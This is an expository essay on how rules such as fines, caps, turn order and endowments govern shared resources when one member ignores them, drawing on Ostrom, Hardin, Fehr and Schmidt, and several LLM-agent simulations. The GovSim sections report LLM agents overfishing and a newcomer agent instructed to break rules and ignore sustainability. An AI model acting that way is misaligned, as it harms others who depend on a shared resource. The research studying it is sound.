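# What rules can and cannot do when one agent in a group ignores them

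## The problem: shared resources, rules, and an agent they do not hold

People who draw on the same fishery, pasture or groundwater basin often make rules about who may take how much. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists study which of those rules work and why. Much of their theory concerns members who will follow a rule if doing so benefits them, but a group may also contain someone who ignores the rules.

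Suppose four boat owners share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The stock replaces 40 tonnes a year, so they agree on a quota of 10 tonnes a boat. Three of them keep to it, but the fourth lands 30 tonnes. The lake loses 60 tonnes that year and gets at most 40 back. The other three could fish less themselves, fine the fourth owner, or chain up her boat. Which of these helps depends on why she landed 30 tonnes, and the others cannot tell that from the catch alone. She may have worked out that the extra fish are worth more than any penalty. The agreement may never have set a quota for her boat. Or she might have fished the same way whatever anyone offered or threatened.

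### The terms

The lake is a common-pool resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom defines this as a resource system large enough that keeping people out is costly, though possible, and where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Her examples include irrigation canals, parking garages and mainframe computers. She separates the stock (the fish in the lake) from the flow (the fish taken out of it). A renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed average replenishment.

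A public good is as hard to keep people away from as a common-pool resource, but using it leaves it intact. One farmer can read the weather forecast without spoiling it for the next. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) treats both attributes as matters of degree. A lake involves both kinds of good. The fish are a common-pool resource, while the upkeep of their spawning grounds is a public good because it benefits even boat owners who paid nothing towards it. Making and enforcing the rules is also a public good.

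Both kinds of good can give rise to a social dilemma, where each member gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. Ostrom (1990) gives an example in *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of the same book, in which two herders share a meadow. Each can graze half the animals the meadow can feed, or as many as he can sell at a profit. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Whatever his neighbour does, a herder earns one unit more by overgrazing, so two herders who reason this way both overgraze and earn nothing.

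That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A herder who returned to restraint alone would lower his payoff from 0 to −1. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, but Ostrom warns against seeing it everywhere. Some shared resources better fit an assurance game, in which mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

In this literature, an institution is the set of rules under which a group acts. In his Nobel lecture, Leonid Hurwicz uses the word for the rules of the game and distinguishes institutions from organisations, which are more like players. On the lake, the quota, the weighing of the catch and the fine for cheating make up an institution, while a fisheries ministry is an organisation. Ostrom defines working rules as the ones people actually use, monitor and enforce, which can differ a good deal from written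 law.

Hurwicz shared the 2007 prize for mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules so that agents who pursue their own ends produce a wanted outcome. For example, if the lake's 40 tonnes are auctioned, each owner bids for her own profit, and a well-designed auction gives the fishing rights to whoever values them most. At 90, he told Twin Cities Business Magazine that economics has two kinds of game, one in which people make only legal moves and a "true game" in which some of them cheat. People who write rules should design them for the true game.

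Researchers now run simulated fisheries with LLM agents as the players. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads the situation and chooses the actions. In these fisheries, each agent receives the size of the stock and its own quota as text and replies with the amount it will catch.

### Ruin, or rules that last

The best-known argument about shared resources is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). It imagines a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. Everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so his loss is only a fraction of −1, or a quarter if there are four equal herdsmen. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and so does everybody else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He saw two ways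 out, private property or coercion agreed to by a majority of the people affected.

Ostrom accepted the logic but disputed how widely it applies. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because they are in jail, but herders and fishers can often meet, talk and make rules. She set out to find cases where they had. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), she reports that her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Eleven of the fishing groups had no organisation, while the other 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. (The article gives inconsistent figures for government-run systems, "40 percent" and 7 out of 12, so it is safer not to compare the two kinds.) Someone had already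 chosen these cases as worth writing up, so they don't show how often shared resources are managed well in general, but they are enough to refute the claim that ruin is inevitable.

Ostrom first hoped to find the specific rules that went with success, and gave up, because those varied too much from place to place. What the long-lived systems had in common was more general. She called these regularities design principles, and in their revised form they run roughly as follows:

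- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
- Most of the people under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch both the takings and the state of the stock.
- Sanctions start very low and grow if the same person offends again.
- Disputes have a quick, cheap, local place to go.
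- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance comes in nested layers.

Ostrom reports that in a later review of over 100 studies, about two-thirds supported the pattern that robust systems had most of these features and failed ones did not.

Hardin and Ostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Hardin's pasture lacked the rules that Ostrom's had. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, note that he acknowledged this in 1998, when he limited his argument to the "unmanaged commons". *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an Econlib encyclopedia entry Hardin wrote after Ostrom's book came out, also acknowledges that some old English pastures escaped ruin by "stinting", which meant limiting each herdsman to a fixed number of animals.

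Ostrom and the Econlib entry agree even more closely about the single offender. Ostrom expects every group to contain people who ignore its norms and take advantage when they can. In the Econlib entry, one "nonangel" among angels is enough to spoil a commons, in two stages. First the nonangel gains while the others lose. Then some of the others notice and start grabbing too. Experimenters call these people conditional cooperators, because they cooperate as long as enough others do. But both sources describe people who weigh gains against losses. A sanction that grows with each offence is based on the assumption that the offender will stop once it is severe enough.

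### Three agents that look alike

"Unconstrained" can mean at least three different things, and the fourth boat on the lake could be any of them.

A selfish agent keeps a rule only when complying leaves it better off than breaking the rule. Ostrom writes this condition as C > B − S, where C is the return from complying, B is the return from breaking the rule, and S is the sanction on someone who is caught. On the lake, C is 10 tonnes of fish and B is 30, so a fine that is certain to be imposed has to be worth more than 20 tonnes. If the owners catch only half of all violations, and the offender judges by the average outcome, the fine has to be worth more than 40. These fines are large, but there is always some fine large enough to make the agent comply.

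An uncapped agent is allowed to take any amount, up to everything left in the stock. The Econlib entry gives the historical example of the "freedom of the seas", which people read as an unlimited right to fish. On the lake, the uncapped agent might be a family with an old charter that the quota agreement did not change. The term describes the agent's rights, not its motives. An uncapped owner is within the rules whether she generously stops at 10 tonnes or selfishly empties the lake.

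An unresponsive agent does not change its behaviour in response to rewards or penalties. Examples are a trawler with a jammed autopilot and an owner with a grudge who wants the lake dead, whatever happens to her. Such an agent is not necessarily harmful, since a machine stuck at 10 tonnes a year would cause the others no trouble. Computer scientists plan for a worst case they call Byzantine, in which a participant may do anything, including sending different false reports to different partners.

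We don't know in advance which of these labels fits an LLM agent. A fine may reach it only as a line of text, and we have to test whether that line changes its next catch.

### What a rule can change

Each rule acts on some part of the situation. Ostrom lists seven types of rule, one for each part that a game theorist has to specify before predicting an outcome. The parts we can change that matter most for the lake overlap with her list.

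| Lever | Example on the lake | Nearest type in Ostrom's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting endowments | Each owner begins with a tradable right to 10 tonnes | None; she treats property rights separately |
| Order of moves | Last year's biggest catcher goes out last | Position rules |
| Permitted actions | No boat may land more than 10 tonnes | Choice rules |
| Payoffs | Every tonne over quota costs a fine | Payoff rules |
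| Information | The harbour posts each boat's catch | Information rules |
| Membership | Two violations cost an owner her mooring | Boundary rules |

Her two remaining types cover which outcomes participants may affect and how a group turns its members' votes into a decision. Each type has many variants. Her team found 27 different boundary rules and 112 choice rules in the case studies.

Membership rules also exist outside fisheries. Zhou and Ianchenko describe how the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, caught university researchers deliberately submitting faulty code in 2021. The developers banned every contributor with a University of Minnesota email address, including people who had done nothing wrong.

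### Incentive rules and hard limits

The levers can also be divided into incentive rules and hard limits. An incentive rule changes the reward for an action, but the agent can still take that action. The environment itself enforces a hard limit, so the agent cannot complete the forbidden action.

Ostrom's example of two herders sharing a meadow shows how an incentive rule works. An outside authority fines each herder 2 units for overgrazing. A herder who overgrazes alone then earns 9 instead of 11, and if both overgraze, each gets −2. Each herder therefore does better by not overgrazing, whatever the other does, and both earn 10. Ostrom notes that this requires an authority that knows how much grazing the meadow can sustain, sees every violation, never fines the innocent and costs nothing to run.

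Her payoffs allow a rough calculation of how much error the scheme can tolerate. A herder who shows restraint gives up 1 unit of profit, so overgrazing must raise a herder's expected fine by more than 1. With a fine of 2, the chance of punishing an offender must exceed the chance of punishing an innocent herder by more than 50 percentage points. If the authority fines 70 percent of the guilty and 30 percent of the innocent, the gap is only 40 points, and the herders go back to overgrazing. A larger fine would leave more room for error.

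Now suppose the only way to land fish is through a gate that weighs each boat's catch and shuts at 10 tonnes. The limit then holds even if nobody wants to comply. Researchers who build systems of many interacting programs call this regimentation and contrast it with enforcement, where a violation remains possible but is punished. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice between the two as part of the designer's problem of getting agents to comply. Most of the levers above can use either method. For example, a quota can be backed by a fine or a gate, and a boat can be expelled by sending its owner a letter or by putting a chain across the harbour mouth.

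A flat prohibition, such as the law against bank robbery, is easy to mistake for a hard limit, such as the vault door. Hardin contrasted that law, which allows no exceptions, with parking fines, which only make a long stay expensive. In the sense used here, though, the law is also an incentive rule, because it leaves robbery possible and attaches a severe penalty, prison.

Hard limits also have weaknesses. Someone has to control the environment, which is easier in software than on open water, and a limit stops only the action it covers. The Econlib entry describes how, when governments limited the number of fishing days or the total catch, fishermen bought more boats and equipment to catch the fish faster. Locking the harbour on closed days would not have prevented this. A hard limit also stops an owner who has a good reason to exceed her quota in an unusual year, a case that an incomplete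 contract may not distinguish from greed.

So whether a rule can restrain the fourth boat's owner depends on both the rule and the kind of owner. A fine that is large and likely enough will bring a selfish owner back to 10 tonnes. An uncapped owner does not owe the fine, because she has broken no rule. The group would first have to write a cap that applies to her, and she may have the standing to refuse it. Fining an unresponsive owner may bring in money, but the lake still loses the fish. A gate or a chained boat would protect the lake, but a letter of expulsion would do so only if somebody could enforce it.

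The three owners usually do not know which of these agents they are dealing with. If they impose a fine and the catch stays at 30 tonnes, the fine may have been too small, or it may be that no fine would have deterred her. Raising it would help them find out which, but they would lose another season's fish in the process.

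## How one agent can bring down a shared resource

How many lost seasons the three owners can withstand depends on how fast the fish grow back and on what the three do once they have seen their neighbour's catch. One agent can ruin a shared resource physically, by taking more than the stock replaces. It can also ruin the resource by prompting the other members to take more, if they hold back only as long as everybody else does.

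### The arithmetic of collapse

So far the lake has regained the same 40 tonnes every year. Real stocks tend to grow back more slowly when fewer fish remain to breed, which makes a large catch more dangerous. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) simulates a simple form of this dependence with four LLM agents that share a pool of 120 units. In each round an ordinary agent takes a multiple of 3, up to 30. What remains then doubles, up to a maximum of 120. If fewer than 12 units remain, nothing grows back.

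If the pool holds P units, the group can take P/2, because the other half doubles and restores the pool to P. An equal share is P/8 for each agent. A full pool therefore supports a total take of 60 a round, or 15 for each agent.

Within a single round, though, an agent always scores higher by taking more. Borah's agents earn 1 point for every 3 units they take, plus a quarter of a point for every unit left in the pool. An agent that takes 3 extra units gains 1 point and loses 0.75. The group as a whole gains 1 point and loses 3, so this is a social dilemma.

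Now suppose three agents take P/8 each, rounded down to a multiple of 3, while the fourth takes 30 whenever it can. (Borah did not run this case, but the outcome follows from the pool rules.)

- Round 1 starts with 120. The three take 15 each and the fourth takes 30, which leaves 45. That doubles to 90.
- In round 2 the three take 9 each. The group takes 57, and the remaining 33 become 66.
- In round 3 the three take 6 each. The group takes 48, and the remaining 18 become 36.
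- In round 4 the three take only 3 each. The fourth takes the other 27, and the pool is empty.

By the end the three have cut their take by four-fifths, and it hasn't helped. Their formula fails because P/8 is a sustainable share only if all four agents take it, and one never does. If they subtract the fourth agent's 30 from the sustainable 60 and divide the rest, they get 10 each, which rounds down to 9. The group then takes 57, the remaining 63 refill the pool to 120, and this can go on indefinitely.

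They can also switch to this second formula after the damage has begun. The table shows the pool at the start of each round, depending on when they switch.

| Round | Never switch | Switch in round 2 | Switch in round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 66 | 102 | 66 |
| 4 | 36 | 108 | 72 |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 84 |

A delay of one round makes the pool much harder to restore. If the other agents switch in round 2, the pool is full again by round 5. If they wait until round 3, they must take nothing for two rounds, and the pool isn't full until round 9. Round 4 is too late, because the fourth agent would take 30 units and leave only 6 even if the others took nothing.

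Let M be the most the rule-breaker can take in a round and O the total that the others take. A pool of P units keeps its level if 2(P − M − O) ≥ P, which simplifies to M + O ≤ P/2. If the others take nothing, the condition becomes M ≤ P/2, so **they can offset a rule-breaker only if its maximum take is no larger than the regrowth**. When M is 30, that holds as long as the pool has at least 60 units. Below 60, the pool shrinks even if the other three take nothing.

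A slower-growing stock must be much larger to withstand the same rule-breaker. If the remainder grows by a factor g instead of doubling, the pool must hold at least gM/(g − 1), where M is the rule-breaker's take. For a stock that grows by 20 percent a round, the minimum is six times M.

The same condition limits how many rule-breakers a group can offset. Two agents who take 30 each use up the whole sustainable 60, so the other two would have to take nothing. The group cannot offset three such agents. It also cannot offset a single uncapped agent who wants everything, because that agent can take whatever the others leave in the pool. Borah also tested uncapped agents, and for most of the models in the main results table, the pool usually collapsed within four rounds.

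On the lake, the fourth boat lands 30 tonnes and the stock regains 40, so the other owners can still save the stock by sharing 10 tonnes among them instead of 30. The weakness of offsetting as a remedy is that the owners who kept the rule bear the loss, while the one who broke it keeps her 30 tonnes. In the pool, the three agents who offset give up 40 percent of their income (9 units instead of 15), while the fourth earns twice its fair share.

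The damage also depends on whether the rule-breaker takes a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of the stock. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a common-pool game in which a restrained agent in a group of four takes an eighth of the stock and an unrestrained one takes a quarter. Under the paper's growth formula, the stock settles at about 44 percent of capacity with one permanently unrestrained agent, and shrinks towards nothing with two. The stock survives a single such agent because the agent's catch shrinks as the stock does, unlike that of the agent who takes 30 whatever happens.

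### Goods that one member can spoil

With a public good, the damage from one defector depends on how the contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often don't, and described two other cases:

- **Sum.** The amount available is the total of all contributions. If four owners each owe 10 towards restocking the lake and one pays nothing, the fund still has 30.
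- **Weakest link.** The amount available is the smallest contribution. If four farms each maintain a stretch of the same flood bank, and three build to 3 metres while the fourth builds nothing, all four farms flood.
- **Best shot.** The amount available is the largest contribution. If each owner watches for storms and warns the rest, the best lookout protects everyone, and a lazy one costs the group nothing.

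In the weakest-link case, Hirshleifer says, each individual "has a veto" on the total. Other goods have a threshold. In one of the games Willis and colleagues use, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes 1 point each, and nothing otherwise. A defector does no harm if the group has more contributors than it needs, but when it has exactly enough, losing one deprives every member of 2 points.

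Weakest-link goods are the least vulnerable to a selfish member. Suppose each metre of flood bank costs a farmer 1 and is worth 2 to each farm it protects. If the other three farmers have built to 3 metres, a selfish farmer also builds to 3 metres, because every metre he leaves out lowers his own protection. In a sum good where each unit contributed returns half a unit to him, he would contribute nothing.

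*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* tested this reasoning in the laboratory. In theory, free riding is lowest in weakest-link goods and highest in best-shot goods. When the subjects moved one after another, the results strongly confirmed the prediction for all three types of public good.

That reassurance applies only to a selfish farmer, who notices that his own land will flood. An unresponsive farmer leaves a gap in the bank anyway. The others then have no reason to maintain their stretches, unless they can build his for him or run a new bank around his land.

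A shared stock can resemble either type. While the rule-breaker takes less than the regrowth, the lake behaves roughly like a sum good, and the group loses only what she takes. Once one member can take more than the regrowth, she can wipe out the fish even if everyone else stops fishing.

### When the others stop holding back

In the arithmetic above, the three agents did what they were told. Real members may not accept 9 units each while somebody else takes 30. The standard way to model their reaction comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. In their model, people care about their own money but also dislike unequal outcomes, and they dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. The utility of player i in a group of n is

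U_i = x_i − [α_i/(n−1)] · Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i/(n−1)] · Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is the player's own payoff, and each sum runs over the other players. The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes having less than others, and β how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

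In a public goods game, four players start with 10 dollars each, and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of the four. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 20 dollars. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Three of the players have α = 1 and β = 0.6.

Suppose first that all four players contribute. If one withdrew, she would have 25 dollars and the others would have 15 each. Being 10 dollars ahead of all three would lower her utility by 6, to 19. She keeps contributing because that gives her a utility of 20.

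If a selfish player who contributes nothing replaces the fourth player, the three contributors get 15 dollars each and he gets 25. Being 10 dollars behind him lowers each contributor's utility by 3.33, to 11.67. If one of them withdraws, she gets 20 dollars, the same as him and 10 more than each of the two who still contribute. Her utility is then 16, so she withdraws. The next player has even more reason to leave, since her utility is 3.33 if she stays and 13 if she leaves. The last contributor has the strongest reason to stop, and everybody ends up with 10 dollars.

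Nothing about these three people changed between the two cases. They are conditional cooperators, and one free rider was enough to make them stop.

The general result needs one more symbol. Let a be what each contributed dollar returns to every member, which was 0.5 in the example. A player with a + β < 1 never contributes, because keeping a dollar gains her 1 − a in money and costs her at most β in discomfort. Let k be the number of such players. Fehr and Schmidt show that if

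k/(n − 1) > a/2

then the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes anything.

A person who is still contributing gains 1 − a in money if she holds back one dollar. She also gains αk/(n − 1) from narrowing the gap with the k free riders, but loses β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1) from moving ahead of the remaining contributors. She keeps contributing only if k/(n − 1) is no larger than (a + β − 1)/(α + β). Since β cannot exceed α and cannot reach 1, this fraction is always smaller than a/2. So once k/(n − 1) passes a/2, contributions cannot be sustained, however much the others care about fairness.

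With four players, n − 1 is 3, so one free rider is certain to bring contributions to zero whenever a is below 2/3. Two are certain to do it at any value of a that makes the game a social dilemma. Above 2/3, one free rider leaves a little room for cooperation. At a = 0.75, which is also the rate Borah's pool pays in a single round, the other three would each need a β of at least 0.75. That means being a dollar ahead of everyone else must take away at least three-quarters of the dollar's value to them. I would not expect to find three such people in a group of four very often.

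The result describes a single round in which everyone knows what the others are like and can respond to a free rider only by contributing less. Fehr and Schmidt explain separately why cooperation survives when members can punish each other. In *Science* in 2006, Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr concluded more broadly that a selfish minority can decide the outcome for everyone when its conduct gives the fair-minded majority a reason to copy it. Under other rules, a fair-minded minority can have the same influence over a selfish majority.

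In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked subjects how much they would contribute to a public good for each possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators and about a third were free riders. If a third of people are free riders, about 80 percent of randomly formed groups of four will contain at least one.

The two routes to collapse make each other worse. To save the pool, the three agents must accept 9 units while the fourth takes 30, a gap of the kind that makes conditional cooperators give up. If they respond by taking their old 15 units, or by taking 30 themselves, they speed up the physical collapse.

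### GovSim and the greedy newcomer

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether groups of LLM agents could keep a shared stock alive. They built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish for 12 months. Each month the agents privately choose a catch, the simulation reveals what everyone took, and they discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it is gone. The group can therefore take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each, and the stock will still recover fully. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

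Most of the models failed. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Many smaller models emptied the lake in the first month, before the agents could talk. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about the agents people use in 2026, but the experiments still help show how a group fails.

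Much of the failure looks like poor foresight rather than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time on average across the three scenarios. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most each agent could catch without shrinking the stock lengthened survival time by about four months on average. Talking also helped, but unevenly. Without the group chat, GPT-4o's fishery still lasted 12 months, but its river lasted 2.4 months instead of 9.2.

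Piatti and colleagues then introduced a rule-breaker. Four GPT-4o agents were told that they cared about their village and had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined. The fifth was told to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish remained. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months.

| GPT-4o | Runs lasting 12 months, without newcomer | With newcomer | Survival time without newcomer | With newcomer |
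| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fishery | 100% | 100% | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Pasture | 20% | 0% | 6.6 months | 4.4 months |
| River | 40% | 0% | 9.2 months | 3.4 months |

The overall drop is only three runs out of 15, all in the two scenarios where the group was already struggling, while the fishery survived every time.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o's fishers were cautious, so the newcomer mostly took fish that they had been leaving in the lake. Without a newcomer they averaged just under 6 tonnes a month each, well below the sustainable 10. Four villagers fishing at that rate take about 24 tonnes, which leaves 26 for a fifth fisher before the stock starts to shrink. The average catch per agent over the year rose from 71 tonnes to 81 when the newcomer came. (The paper's comparison suggests a fall, but the baseline it uses, 108.8 tonnes, matches GPT-4-turbo's result and not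 GPT-4o's.)

The other reason is that the newcomer listened. In the example that Piatti and colleagues describe, it took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. GovSim lets any agent ask for the entire stock, so every agent in it is uncapped. By the offset condition, the villagers could not have saved the lake through their own restraint if the newcomer had refused to cut back, so they could only try to persuade it. An agent with the same instructions that ignored the group chat would have been a much harder test.

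### What later simulations found

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. The models that had passed or failed in the original got the same results, and a newer one, DeepSeek-V3, also passed. They then mixed models in the same group, which comes closer to a "bad apple" experiment. The bad apple was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was not instructed to be greedy. Five copies of it emptied the lake in the first month.

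| Group of five | Average survival time |
| --- | --- |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 months |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 months |

Surprisingly, one GPT-4o-mini agent caused the fishery to collapse within four months when it joined four copies of GPT-4-turbo, a model that had managed the lake perfectly on its own. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 lost nothing when the same model joined them. Yet Curvo and colleagues report that in both groups GPT-4o-mini took too much at first, then reduced its catch to a sustainable level after the other agents talked to it.

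Simple arithmetic suggests how both things could be true. Suppose one agent takes 20 tonnes in the first month and the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tonnes, which double to 80. Everyone then agrees to take 10 tonnes a month and keeps to it, but their combined catch of 50 tonnes is sustainable only when the lake is full. The stock at the start of each month falls from 80 to 60 to 20, and in the fourth month the lake is emptied, even though everyone has kept the agreement since the second.

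The reported figures fit this fairly well. In the GPT-4-turbo group, 69 percent of harvests were above the sustainable limit. One agent out of five can account for at most 20 percentage points of that, so the rest must have come from the well-behaved model. The average catch was 32 tonnes per agent, compared with 36 under the fixed quota in the example. This is a reconstruction, though, and the agents might have caught different amounts from month to month. In the group that survived, only 6 percent of harvests were above the limit, and Curvo and colleagues say the stronger agents fished below it when they needed to prevent a collapse.

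If this is right, a quota needs either some slack or a way to adjust. With a fixed quota of 8 tonnes each instead of 10, the fish stock in the example would be back to its full size two months after the same 20-tonne catch. The group earns slightly more with a quota set at the maximum the stock can sustain, as long as nobody breaks it.

Curvo and colleagues also found that a game's description can change how models play it. They replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and somebody has to remove it, but kept the mathematical structure. Several models that had emptied the lake within two months, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house habitable for all 12 months. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would play both games the same way. So even a model that overfishes may not be selfish in that sense, and it is risky to predict its response to a fine from the payoffs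 alone.

A group can also ruin its resource with no rule-breaker in it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve that recharges itself, and repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. The agents were told to keep their own electricity running, and they could neither talk to each other nor see what the others took. All three models preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand stayed within the fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, all three drew the reserve below the level at which it recharges fastest by rounds 5 to 7, although the researchers calculated that sustainable use was still possible. Blaming a collapse on one bad agent therefore requires first running the same group without that agent.

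Willis and colleagues studied how selfish conduct spreads when people choose their agents by results. They had three models write strategies as computer code, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. The users switch to the selfish setting because they see that it earns more. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's players, they don't resent being behind.

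In GovSim itself, the agents could only talk. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own rules as short programs and vote on them, including rules to penalise large catches or remove a member. The agents readily drafted rules for removing members, even when the stock could no longer support all five, but almost always voted those rules down.

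## Endowments, turn order and caps

Before anyone uses the resource, a group can set rules for who owns what at the start, who moves when, and how much each member may take. These rules don't require fines or votes to expel members. The lake's owners could give each boat ownership of 10 tonnes of fish, send the fourth boat out last, or close the harbour gate once that boat has landed its limit.

### Bosses and kings

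Elinor Ostrom helped test all three kinds of rule in the laboratory. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 students into 70 anonymous groups of four, and each group played a single round for real money.

In the private version, each player starts with $10 and can move any of it into a group fund. Every dollar moved becomes $3, and the four players share the fund equally. A player who contributes x_i earns

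10 − x_i + (3/4) · Σ x_j

In the common version, the players start with nothing of their own and a group fund of $120. Each can take out up to $30, in steps of $3, but $3 from the fund is worth only $1 in a player's own account. A player who takes z_i earns

z_i/3 + (120 − Σ z_j)/4

Both sums run over all four players.

The two games are mathematically equivalent. If the $120 is treated as four shares of $30, contributing x dollars has the same effect on everyone's earnings as leaving 3x dollars of a share in the fund. Contributing all $10 therefore matches leaving the whole share, and contributing nothing matches taking it all. A player who takes z dollars leaves 30 − z, so 3x = 30 − z, and substituting that into the first formula gives the second. In both versions the group earns $120 if everybody cooperates fully and $40 if nobody does. A selfish player won't cooperate in either, because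 $3 in the fund returns 75 cents to her but is worth $1 in her own account.

Cox and colleagues crossed these two starting points with three power structures:

- Four equals all move at once.
- Three "workers" move first. A "boss" sees what they did and then moves, under the same limits as everyone else.
- Three "peasants" move first. A "king" sees what they did and then moves without a cap. He can take everything the peasants left in the common fund, or everything they contributed to the private one.

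Replacing an equal with a boss changes only the turn order, and replacing a boss with a king removes only the cap. In the common version, putting one player last had no detectable effect on how much the group left in the fund (p = 0.71), while removing that player's cap cut it sharply (p < 0.01). In the private version, groups contributed less with a boss than as equals (p = 0.05), but the further drop with a king was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The conditions without a king had only seven to nine groups each, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect of turn order.

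Moving last gives a player information, but it also lets the others secure something first. Any peasant can guarantee herself $10 by taking her full $30 before the king moves. If an uncapped king went first in the common version, he could take all $120 and leave the others with nothing. An upstream farmer on an irrigation canal is placed much like a king who moves first. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* calls small irrigation systems probably the most common example of an unequal commons. Sending the fourth boat out last would therefore protect the other owners' catches, but not the fish they leave in the lake.

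The table shows who earned less because of the king's power. Its first two rows compare each player's move with a full $30 share, so a negative number means the player took more than a share. The earnings are calculated from the original paper's averages and the payoff formula, and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Average | Boss, private | King, private | King, common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
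| Each first mover's addition to the fund | $16.44 | $15.84 | $13.41 |
| Last mover's addition to the fund | $10.62 | −$0.63 | −$18.16 |
| Last mover's earnings | $21.40 | $21.90 | $21.60 |
| Each first mover's earnings | $19.50 | $16.40 | $11.00 |

The kings ended up only slightly richer than the bosses. A king gains only 25 cents from each $3 he takes, after losing his own share of the fund, and every peasant loses 75 cents. In the common version, the peasants earned barely more than the $10 they would have had if everybody had taken as much as possible.

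### Why the starting point mattered

The peasants behaved much the same in both versions, and the gap between $15.84 and $13.41 could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The kings, however, took 63 cents beyond a full share when the money began as private property and $18.16 when it began as a common fund.

No theory in which people care only about final payoffs can explain this, because the available payoffs are identical. That rules out pure selfishness and the dislike of inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Cox and colleagues explain it by reciprocity. A peasant who puts half her money into an empty fund has given something, while one who leaves half her share in a full fund has taken the other half, so the king is responding to different acts even though he faces the same sums.

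Reciprocity explains the difference between the versions better than it explains the choices within them. If kings reciprocate, they should treat generous peasants better than greedy ones. A regression on all 53 bosses and kings found no significant effect of how much the first movers had left (p = 0.34), and the estimate had the opposite sign to the one reciprocity predicts.

The gap itself also calls for some caution. After noticing the striking difference between the two versions, Cox and colleagues doubled the number of king groups to rule out a small-sample fluke, but adding subjects after seeing the result makes a false positive more likely. The difference in total group contributions between the two king games has a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012), a later paper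 on these games, reports the same pattern, in which the two versions are similarly efficient among equals but the common-endowment version is significantly less efficient once one player has more power.

If the effect is real, giving each boat its own 10 tonnes could make a powerful owner gentler than dividing up an open lake would, even when the amounts are the same. It would work only on an owner whose behavior depends on how the others have treated her, and not on one who ignores property rights.

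### Who should hold the larger share

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies repeated public goods games in which players differ in their endowments, the money they start with, and in their productivity, how much value their contributions create. In the experiment, total welfare was highest when the more productive players also had the larger endowments. When the less productive players had them, cooperation quickly broke down.

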